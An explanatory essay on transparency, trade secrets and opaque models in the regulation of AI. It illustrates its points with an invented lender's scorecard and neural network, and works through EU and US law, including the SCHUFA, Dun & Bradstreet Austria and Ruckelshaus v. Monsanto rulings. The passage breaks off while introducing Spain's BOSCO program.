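# Transparency, trade secrets and opaque models in the regulation of AI

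## What is hidden in an AI system, and from whom

Banks use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to filter job applications, and some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The people affected often ask how the system reached its result, and so do judges, regulators and journalists. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates research on how to explain such results to the 1970s, when "expert systems", which ran on rules that people had written by hand, grew too complicated for their users to follow. Many current systems derive their rules from data instead, which makes their results harder to explain.

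Transparency means making information about an AI system, such as its data, rules, code, tests or effects, available to someone outside it. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output, in terms its recipient can understand and use. The model is the part of the system that turns facts about a case into a score or a prediction. It is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, as with a short scorecard or a small decision tree (a branching series of questions), and opaque if no person can follow the calculation even with full access to the model.

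Not all writers use these terms this way. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made that decision. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one line of arithmetic:

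Score = ½ × annual income in thousands of dollars + 10 × accounts in good standing − 15 × late payments

The lender approves anyone who reaches 50 points. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 and has one account in good standing and no late payments. She gets 30 points for her income and 10 for her account, a total of 40, so the lender refuses her. Anyone who can see the rule can also see that an income of $80,000 or a second account would have changed the outcome.

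The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, but it cannot observe that in advance. It uses income, accounts and late payments as proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for repayment. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO used late payments and accounts in good standing among its features, and that it gave interpretability as a reason for choosing a simple statistical model.

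The scorecard is interpretable in Lipton's strict sense: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. By that standard, a model's size matters as much as its type. If the lender's scorecard had 400 features, each with its own points, every step would still be easy arithmetic, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. Lipton concludes that a very large points system or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, though she also holds that no single definition of interpretability will fit every field.

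### The same job done by a neural network

The lender could replace the scorecard with a neural network, which consists of many small calculating units in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each of the applicant's three figures by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The units in the second layer do the same with the first layer's outputs. A final unit turns the second layer's outputs into one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay.

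Nobody chooses the weights. A training program starts with random ones, runs the network on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, and measures how far the estimates are from those outcomes. For each weight, it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the estimates fit the past loans well, and the lender hopes they will fit new ones.

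With three inputs and two layers of 100 units, the network has 10,601 weights and constants, while the scorecard has four numbers, counting the cut-off. Suppose the lender publishes all 10,601. One unit in the first layer might multiply income in thousands by 0.02, accounts by −0.7 and late payments by 0.4, add the results and subtract 0.1. For the refused applicant, that gives 1.2 − 0.7 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. With a second account, the sum would be −0.3 and the unit would pass on zero. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it does not explain the refusal. The 0.4 does not measure anything a loan officer has a word for, and each of the 100 units in the next layer combines it with the outputs of 99 others.

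A reader cannot find the effect of a late payment anywhere in the network's list of 10,601 numbers. The scorecard takes 15 points off for a late payment, whoever the applicant is, but in the network the effect depends on the applicant's other figures, which help determine which units pass on a number and which pass on zero. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, would give a different list that produces exactly the same decisions.

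The lender's own engineers know how the training went and can run the network on any applicant they like, but they cannot work out the reasons for its decisions from the weights either. This is only a toy example, whereas a commercial lender might feed in hundreds of features, and the largest language models have many billions of weights.

### Each without the others

Publishing the network's weights provides transparency but not an explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues point out more generally that transparency can simply mean releasing information as it stands, and that making it intelligible takes further work.

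A lender can also explain a decision while keeping its model secret. Suppose it goes back to its scorecard, keeps it confidential, and writes to the refused applicant that she had too few accounts in good standing and that it would have approved the loan if she had one more. The letter is true and she can act on it, but it doesn't disclose the weights or the cut-off. She can also dispute it. Lipton suggests that a useful explanation must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and must come with some way of changing the decision if those claims are false. If she has a second account that the lender's records missed, she can prove it and ask for a new score.

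A scorecard that a lender keeps locked in a safe is still an interpretable model, but that doesn't help an applicant who can't see it. The lender could also refuse her without giving a reason. An opaque model can still come with an explanation, because a second method can produce one after the network has given its output. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it may not be faithful to the network's own calculation.

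In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced a real counterpart to the invented scorecard. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and uses twelve criteria, each with points that consumers can add up themselves. The older method used about 100 criteria according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), and 250 according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* SCHUFA calls the new score the first completely transparent one in the world. Hesse also reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found in September that SCHUFA maintains other scores, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. A company can therefore disclose one model while keeping others secret, so an applicant needs to know which one the bank consulted.

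### Three sources of opacity, three remedies

In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an outsider may fail to understand an algorithm. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is the mismatch between the way machine learning calculates over a great many variables at once and the way people reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recalls that her purpose was practical, since each source of opacity calls for its own remedy.

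The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which requires no technical advance, only someone who can compel or persuade the owner to disclose. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) nevertheless rates this kind of opacity as difficult to eliminate, because companies and governments have a clear interest in keeping it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that in some cases a solution may not be desirable.

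*The Tyranny of Data?* recommends better education in computational thinking where the obstacle is literacy, along with independent experts who advise the people affected. How much help an applicant needs depends on the form of the information. She can follow the lender's scorecard with school arithmetic if it is printed on a card, but she needs a programmer if the same scorecard is written into ten thousand lines of banking software.

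Experts do not remove the opacity of the network. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that even people competent to understand such a system may be unable to examine all of it, because it has so many connections and weights. The lender can either return to a model that people can follow or keep the network and equip it to give explanations. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes the first option, while conceding that the simpler model might predict less accurately, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes the second. Rudin rejects the second option for high-stakes decisions. The lender created this opacity when it chose the network, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, stress that decision-makers control the degree of opacity through their choice of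 algorithm.

These sources of opacity can also overlap. If a court orders a vendor to disclose a secret neural network, the network is no longer secret, but the judge is left with a list of weights that she cannot interpret. Outsiders cannot tell beforehand whether disclosure will have this result. The term "black box" obscures the difference between secrecy and complexity because, as Rudin points out, it covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and proprietary functions that are kept secret. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. A defendant with a high COMPAS score cannot tell whether the formula is simple or too complicated for even an expert to understand.

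### What a lender can disclose, and to whom

Cofone and Strandburg argue that any disclosure rule involves choices about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. Arguments about disclosure often overlook these choices and treat an organisation as either revealing its algorithm or not. For the lender's scorecard, at least seven things could be revealed.

| Object of disclosure | In the lender's case | What a recipient can do with it |
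|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The score predicts repayment | Ask whether that is the right thing to predict |
| Training data | The past loans behind the weights, their source and the people they cover | Notice that a group is missing or rare |
| Features | Income, accounts, late payments | Correct a wrong entry, or object to a feature |
| Code | The program that looks up the figures and adds the points | Find programming mistakes, given the skill |
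| Weights | ½, 10 and −15, with the cut-off of 50 | Calculate any applicant's score, or copy the scorecard |
| Error rates | How often the lender approves people who default and refuses people who would have repaid, group by group | Judge how well the score works, and for whom |
| Reasons for one decision | "One account too few" | Contest the refusal, or know what to change |

If the lender switches to the neural network, it can still disclose most of this. The purpose, data, features and error rates are as easy to state as before. The code becomes less informative, since a few generic lines can run almost any network and the results of training are stored in the weights. A competitor could still use the weights to copy the model, but an applicant could no longer see from them why she failed. Only the reasons for an individual decision become hard to supply. Cofone and Strandburg draw on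 how much can still be disclosed when they argue that technical opacity is an exaggerated obstacle to useful disclosure. Their argument is sound for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender treats groups differently, but less helpful to the woman with 40 points, who wants to know about her own case.

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate one of its two error rates.

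The applicant is the decision subject, the person the system makes a decision about, and she has most use for the reasons and the data held on her. The public can use the system's purpose and error rates to judge whether the lender does its job well. A competitor can use the weights to avoid the cost of developing its own scorecard, or to build a better one, which Cofone and Strandburg count as a gain for society. The difficulty with publication is that these audiences overlap, so anything the lender tells the public also reaches its applicants and competitors.

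Disclosure to a narrower audience avoids this. A court can let only the other side's lawyers and experts see the scorecard, under a confidentiality order, or a judge can examine it without showing it to the other party or the public (in camera review). A regulator can demand the scorecard for supervision. An auditor, someone other than the builder who examines the system against stated criteria, can inspect everything and publish only the findings. Recipients also need different levels of detail. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. A crash investigator needs a record of every step in the car's processing, while the driver, just before the crash, needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

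### The objections to transparency

New York City assigns children to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers, but does not tell parents how the process works. According to Cofone and Strandburg, school officials justify this by citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. Elsewhere, organisations that use machine learning also argue that nobody could understand the algorithm anyway.

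The trade secrecy objection is that disclosure would give competitors information that is valuable because it is secret, which would weaken the incentive to develop better systems. The gaming objection is that people who know which proxies a system uses will change them to get a favourable decision without becoming more eligible for it. The objection from inherent opacity is that some of the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, calculate in a way that nobody can translate into the reasons the rules require.

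## The case for keeping algorithms as trade secrets

A lender that refuses to publish its scorecard usually calls it a trade secret. Much of what companies want to hide does not meet the legal definition of that term.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of well-known parts can qualify if the combination itself is not known. Trivial information and the skills that employees pick up in the normal course of their work do not qualify. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, describes this as the first definition common to the member states, which had protected trade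 secrets very unevenly.

The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets out much the same test at the federal level. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Eligible information includes formulas, methods, programs and codes. Most states also have their own version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States*.

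### Which parts of a system qualify

Source code often qualifies as a trade secret. WIPO's *Trade secrets and digital objects*, guidance from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts digital data, algorithms and programming code as possible trade secrets in their own right. The invented lender's banking software would probably qualify, but the few generic lines that run its neural network would not, because programmers in the field already know them. The public often loses little when code stays secret. Beaudouin and colleagues note that source code may add little to anyone's understanding of how a system works, except in a serious lawsuit or accident investigation.

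The case for trade secret protection is strongest for weights, because a rival cannot look them up and could use them immediately. The lender must still guard them. The Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) advises AI companies to track who gains access to their data, flag suspicious activity and mark materials as confidential. A lender that sent its weights to contractors with no duty of confidentiality could lose its protection. SCHUFA can no longer claim the published point values of its new score as a trade secret, though it may still be able to claim the formulas behind its other scores.

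A list of features is harder to defend as a trade secret. Every lender knows that income and late payments help to predict repayment, so none of the invented lender's three features would qualify on its own. An unusual feature might qualify, as might an unusual selection from several hundred. The lender's record of past loans is a better candidate, because nobody else has it and a rival could train a model on it. A short description of the record's source, its dates and the people it covers would help a rival much less.

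Error rates hardly qualify as trade secrets. If a lender reveals that it wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten, its rivals learn how well the model works but nothing about how to build one. The public can still learn a great deal from the figures. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong in 10% of cases overall, but wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another. They argue that courts should reject any claim that such figures give away an innovation. A lender with embarrassing figures could answer that publishing them would damage its business, and the preamble to the Directive mentions harm to "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value. But on that reading, almost any bad news about a product would be a trade secret.

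Information that meets every condition can still be subject to disclosure. The European Union's Directive leaves in place all rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, accordingly treat trade secrets as a conditional constraint on transparency. The American definitions target misappropriation by means such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, and a regulator who demands a model under a statute does none of these things. Trade secret law therefore protects a company against thieves and disloyal employees, but it doesn't settle whether lawmakers should compel disclosure. The main reason against compelling it is economic.

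### The innovation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building a good model is costly.
2. Disclosure lets rivals copy the model without paying that cost.
3. A company that expects rivals to copy its model expects a lower return, and so invests less.
4. Compelled disclosure therefore leaves society with fewer good models.

Suppose the lender can build a better model for $3 million, and the model will save it $1 million a year in bad loans. Once rivals have the same model, competition forces every lender to pass the saving on to borrowers. Leaving interest aside, the lender therefore needs three years alone with the model to recover its money. It would not build the model if it had to publish the weights on the first day, but it would if it could wait five years, and borrowers would benefit from the sixth year. Even if every premise holds, then, the argument supports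 secrecy only for a limited time.

The first premise is true of only some models. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision-maker often already has most of what it needs. A lender, for example, accumulates loan records in the ordinary course of business, while an outsider might find them prohibitively expensive to assemble. That makes the secret valuable to rivals, but it doesn't mean the lender paid much for it. This point is weaker for a large language model, whose developer has to buy a great deal of computing time.

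Cofone and Strandburg also treat error rates as a clue to how much a company invested in its system. In their view, a company whose system makes few mistakes has the best claim to secrecy, and it would be "almost perverse" to protect a poor system in order to encourage more like it. Error rates are only a rough guide to investment, because some outcomes are cheap to predict well, and a company can spend heavily on predicting others and still do badly.

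The second premise depends on what the company discloses. A rival that obtains a model's weights can run the model, but one that sees only a statement of purpose or a table of error rates cannot. The premise also depends on how soon rivals could have worked out the secret themselves, which trade secret law allows.

### Why a private system is hard to copy lawfully

A patent gives its owner an exclusive right for a fixed term, whereas a trade secret gives no exclusive right and usually ends through independent invention or reverse engineering. Anyone who discovers the same thing through their own work may use it. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, describes reverse engineering as examining an item to discern how it works. All state trade secret laws permit it. The European Union's Directive also permits it for anyone who lawfully has the product, unless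 a valid contract forbids it. Cofone and Strandburg write that, for most industrial products, the time rivals need for either method is roughly proportional to the investment the invention required.

In principle, a rival could reverse engineer the lender's scorecard with very little information. If it guessed that the lender adds up points for three features, it would need only the lowest income that wins approval in each of three cases:

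- $80,000 with one account and no late payments
- $60,000 with two accounts and no late payments
- $90,000 with two accounts and one late payment

An extra account is therefore worth $20,000 of income, and a late payment costs $30,000. That is the whole rule in different units.

In practice, the rival has no lawful way to run this test. It could buy a machine and take it apart, but a lender gives each applicant only a decision, and only the lender sees all the decisions together. To find the three thresholds, the rival would have to submit a series of false applications, and American trade secret law lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A neural network would require far more applications, because the effect of each feature depends on the others.

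Independent invention is also difficult because a rival needs to know which borrowers repaid, which an established bank can learn from its own customers but a newcomer cannot. The lender that needed three years to recover its $3 million might therefore keep its advantage for thirty years. Systems that the public can query, such as chatbots, are easier to study, though Cofone and Strandburg note that ChatGPT's terms of use forbid reverse engineering.

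### When the inventor already has a reward

The third premise is that the inventor needs secrecy to earn a return. If a city's own staff write the algorithm that assigns school places, taxpayers have already paid for it, and Cofone and Strandburg see no need for secrecy to encourage innovation. If the city commissions a system to its own design, the vendor can include the development cost in its price. The premise is more plausible for a product that a vendor builds at its own risk and sells off the shelf to many agencies. But a vendor with a bespoke contract may also hope to reuse the work for its next customer, so a city that insists on publication should expect a higher bid.

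Private companies may have other rewards, including copyright, patents and the advantage of being first to market. However, Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* points out that copyright does not cover functional parts of an AI system, such as the model's architecture or the training method. Being first helps only until rivals catch up, which may happen immediately if the model's weights are published. Being first is a better reward for a company whose strength lies in its customers, its service or a steady supply of new data.

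Cofone and Strandburg also doubt the third premise because profits encourage good innovation only if buyers can tell good products from bad ones, and buyers of decision systems often can't, even after years of use. Even a lender can only estimate how many good applicants it turns away. If nobody can check a system's quality, secrecy may protect investment in the wrong things.

The evidence on whether trade secrecy encourages innovation is mixed and indirect. A WIPO guide to trade secrets cites an OECD study that found better innovation performance in economies with stronger trade secret protection. Strong courts may explain both, and a law against stealing secrets differs from an exemption from disclosure rules. Cofone and Strandburg cite two studies in which better disclosure in patents led to more follow-on innovation by others. But a patent holder keeps its exclusive right after disclosure,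 whereas a lender that publishes its model's weights loses the protection that secrecy gave it.

### Secrecy as cover

Cofone and Strandburg also question the motives of those who make the argument. In their account, a company that makes decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing is partly an agent of the public, because laws such as those against discrimination give it duties to the public. But the public cannot see how much care the company takes, so the company can spend too little on accuracy or spend its money on fixing the errors most likely to bring complaints.

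Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that predicts crimes for police departments. They cite an analysis in which 99.4% to 99.9% of its predictions, depending on the type of crime, were false alarms. They argue that a police department will complain if the program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say. A vendor in this position has reason to want secrecy both to keep out competitors and to keep the public from finding out how poor the product is. Since only the first reason sounds respectable, Cofone and Strandburg expect companies to exaggerate it, and they want rules that do not let companies choose whether to disclose. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, likewise argues that the law overprotects AI code, algorithms and training data, at the expense of public health and safety.

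This is an argument from incentives. The examples show that organisations build and buy bad systems, but not that they claimed trade secrecy to hide them. Amazon, another of the examples, discovered through its own tests that its CV-screening program disadvantaged women. Cofone and Strandburg say that warnings about disclosure should not be ignored. A company's incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask it for evidence, but its claim may still be true.

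### The defenders' reply

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects small firms, which rely on trade secrets even more than large ones do, according to the preamble to the European Union's Directive. If a start-up finds a better way to score people with short credit histories but has to publish its weights, an established bank can offer the same service to millions of customers within weeks. Most other ways of profiting from the invention also favour the bank, because it has the brand, the customers and the patent lawyers. A disclosure rule meant to restrain powerful companies could therefore strengthen them.

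The start-up also needs the earnings from its first model to pay for the second, and investors who saw a rival copy the first may not want to fund another. Other firms may lose too. European lawmakers argued that trade secret protection helps businesses and research institutions exchange knowledge, because a partner who receives a secret has to keep it. CMS's *European Commission publishes report on the legal protection of trade secrets*, a law firm's summary, reports that many firms are willing to share data but hesitate, partly because they fear losing control of it. A duty to publish could make them more hesitant.

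Disclosure also cannot be undone, whereas a regulator that wrongly keeps a model secret can correct the mistake by publishing it later.

These are serious objections to publishing weights and training data, but they hardly apply to publishing error rates or to disclosure to a regulator who is bound to keep the secret. Delay also harms people, such as applicants wrongly refused a mortgage, who cannot get the lost years back.

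### When disclosure is a taking of property

In the United States, the owner of a trade secret also has a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether disclosing a trade secret can be such a taking.

Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it, which required submitting test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the required health, safety and environmental data. Amendments in 1978 allowed the EPA to disclose most such data to the public and to use one company's data to assess a later applicant's product. The first company had ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For most other data, later applicants had to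 offer the first company compensation during the first fifteen years. Monsanto sued, and a district court blocked these provisions.

The justices held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law recognises it as such, as Monsanto said Missouri law did. Its value lies in exclusive access, so disclosure destroys the property even if the owner can still use the data. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, which varied with the date it did so.

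| Date of submission | Promise of confidentiality | Is disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None in the pesticide law | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Explicit, for data that the company marked as trade secrets and the EPA accepted as such | It can be, if it breaks the promise and the company goes uncompensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new amendments | No |

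After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for the right to sell. The Court required only that such terms be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. In the middle period, by contrast, Monsanto was entitled to rely on the government's explicit guarantee. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. She argued that companies had good reason to expect secrecy then too, because a general criminal statute already barred officials from disclosing trade secrets without authority and government policy before 1970 was to keep such data confidential.

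Monsanto could not stop the disclosure even for the middle period. The Court set aside the district court's order because a company that can sue for compensation afterwards has no right to block a taking that the law authorises.

On this reasoning, lawmakers who require developers to submit a model for approval have a strong legal position if they announce in advance what they will publish, but they may have to pay compensation if they promise confidentiality and then break that promise. The reasoning applies less well when a company gets nothing in exchange, for example when a lender that needs no approval for its scorecard is suddenly required to publish it. xAI has brought a takings claim against a California law on training data. A federal court found the claim too abstract to justify blocking the law at that stage, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic,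 2026).

The case also offers some evidence on whether disclosure deters investment. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Monsanto continued to expand its research and submit data after the 1978 amendments, though the ten years of exclusive use presumably encouraged it to do so.

Monsanto's test results had value as trade secrets because a competitor could use them to register its own pesticide or improve its technology. The Court distinguished the loss of that value from sales lost when published data reveal a product's harmful side effects. Those sales are lost because the product is worth less to consumers, and the Court held that such a loss cannot be the taking of a trade secret. By the same logic, a lender whose published error rates drove applicants away could not claim compensation for losing them.

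## When a person or the public asks how a decision was reached

In the European Union, the disclosure duty that matters most to the applicant whom the hypothetical lender refused comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The United States has no equivalent general right, so American courts have mostly asked whether a secret method makes a procedure unfair.

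### Who owes the explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

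Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company what data it holds on them. If the company has made an automated decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, and lawyers long disputed whether the right existed.

Credit scores posed a further difficulty because an agency calculates the score and a bank acts on it. The bank could say it did not know how the score was calculated, and the agency could say it had not refused anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed this in a December 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked about her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The CJEU held that calculating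 a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the result. In such cases, the agency must also provide the explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK a score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more.

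CK won that case in October 2019, but the agency added nothing to its earlier answer. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless considered that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court found clear signs that the answer was wrong. According to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, yet she had lost a €10 contract because of the assessment the operator used.

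The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the agency would have to disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure, and what should happen if some of the information was a trade secret.

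The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" means that if the real assessment differed from the one the agency described to someone in CK's position, the agency has to explain the difference.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender's 10,601 published weights would be inadequate for the same reason. This reasoning also limits what CK can demand. The CJEU cites guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm, so much of the expert's list goes beyond what an explanation must include.

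The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They also held that the complexity of a system does not relieve a company of the duty to explain it, so neural networks are not exempt.

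The judges derived this from the purpose of the right. CK is entitled to state her view and contest the decision, and she can do neither properly without knowing the reasons for it, so an explanation is sufficient if it enables her to do both.

### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that provision because EU law requires access and trade secrecy to be weighed against each other in each case, so a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

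If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the company, decides how much the customer may see. This is called in camera review, and the dispute here concerned a €10 phone contract. Trade secrets count in that decision, but under the GDPR's preamble they should not lead to a refusal of all information.

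This is a considerable change for companies, which could previously end the matter by claiming a trade secret. But the court gave little guidance on how to balance the competing interests. It did not say whether weights deserve more protection than a list of features, or whether a refused mortgage should count for more than a refused phone contract. The judgment also leaves CK dependent on the authority, which may decide to keep other customers' scores from her, even though they would have let her test the agency's account.

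### What counts as an answer

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It said it would apply the ruling immediately and that violations could lead to fines. It added that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, and that the answer had to address the individual's own case.

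The authority showed what it meant in a September 2025 decision. A man had hired a service to find him energy contracts. In October 2023 the service applied to a supplier on his behalf, and within one minute he received a welcome email and then a rejection because of his credit standing. The supplier had queried the credit agency KSV1870, which, by his account, gave him a "RiskIndicator" of 403. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more.

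KSV1870 argued that its method of calculation was a trade secret and that the man was entitled only to the principle behind it. It had sent him a list of variables and told him that they could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025) found this worthless as an explanation, because a variable can have no other kind of effect. Most people already know that missed payments lower a credit score, but the man still could not tell whether his data were right or what would have changed the outcome.

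The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper answer, which had to:

- identify the personal data used and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation
- show how much each input matters and how it influences the result
- describe how the score can affect the making, performance or ending of a contract
- be easy for an average person to find and understand

The supplier owed this answer even though its automated decision was lawful. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had neither a contract with the man nor his consent, so the authority also forbade it to calculate scores about him for automated decisions unless he agreed. Both companies could appeal, which would normally suspend the order.

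In late 2025 the Wiesbaden Administrative Court applied a similar standard in its final ruling in the original SCHUFA case. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the woman had a score of 85.96%, and SCHUFA had not explained which factors and weights produced it. The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that the judges found abstract information insufficient and required an explanation of how SCHUFA had arrived at her particular profile. The data protection commissioner must now take action against SCHUFA, but may choose which action.

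Courts still disagree about trade secrets. In 2025 one Bavarian court held that secrecy did not prevent a customer from learning how much each input had contributed to her score, while another let a credit agency keep the parameters and weights secret. The CJEU requires judges to weigh the competing interests, so they can reach different conclusions.

### The need for a decision

A person also has to show that there was an automated decision to explain. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled in the case of a man who had asked a credit agency about his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and a lower court thought it was enough that such a score could lead to the automatic refusal of a payment method. The higher court overturned that judgment because the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision that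 significantly affected the person, and the lower court had not established that there was one.

The ruling follows from the wording of the GDPR, but it makes the right hard to use. If a shop refuses to let a customer pay by invoice, the customer may never learn that a score was the reason, and the agency may not know how the shop used the score. Some courts are more lenient about proof. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a 2025 judgment in which the Bamberg Regional Court inferred the score's decisive role from its commercial use and from letters from banks. The CJEU may rule on the subject again, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further reference to the court on credit checks under Article 22.

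Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act fills part of the gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human made the final decision. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it supplements the GDPR. However, the organisation that used the system has to give the explanation, and a bank that buys credit scores from an agency may not know how the agency calculates them.

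### A letter to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender's refused applicant lives in Vienna. An adequate letter to her might read:

> Our program decided on your application automatically. It adds points for income and accounts in good standing, subtracts points for late payments, and approves anyone who reaches 50. You scored 40, so it refused the loan. You received 30 points for an annual income of $60,000 and 10 for one account in good standing, and we have no record of late payments. With a second account in good standing or an income of $80,000, you would have received the loan. If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us proof and we will recalculate your score. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision, and tell us why you disagree with it.

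She can check this letter against her own records and act on it. The letter also reveals most of the scorecard. It states the cut-off, and a reader can work out that $1,000 of income is worth half a point and an account is worth ten. Only the 15 points for a late payment are missing, and the letter to the next applicant with a late payment will reveal those, so a rival would need two letters to copy the whole model.

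The lender therefore has a secret to protect, and it could ask the authority to let it leave out the points. The letter would still state the figures the lender used and the two changes that would have led to approval. The CJEU's suggestion favors this shorter version, whereas the Datenschutzbehörde's demand to show how much each input matters favors the longer one. The conflict is sharpest for a tiny scorecard, since one letter would reveal very little of a model with 400 features.

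With the neural network, the lender could rerun the applicant's case with a second account and report the result without revealing any weights. The lender would have much more trouble describing the principles that the network had actually applied.

### BOSCO and the public's request for the code

CK wanted to know about her own case, while the Spanish foundation Civio wanted to know whether a government program treated everyone correctly. The program, BOSCO, belongs to the Ministry for Ecological Transition, and electricity companies use it to check whether applicants qualify for a discount on their bills as vulnerable consumers. Public regulations set out the criteria. People wrote BOSCO's rules, and a programmer with the code could read them, so the program is opaque only because the state keeps it secret.

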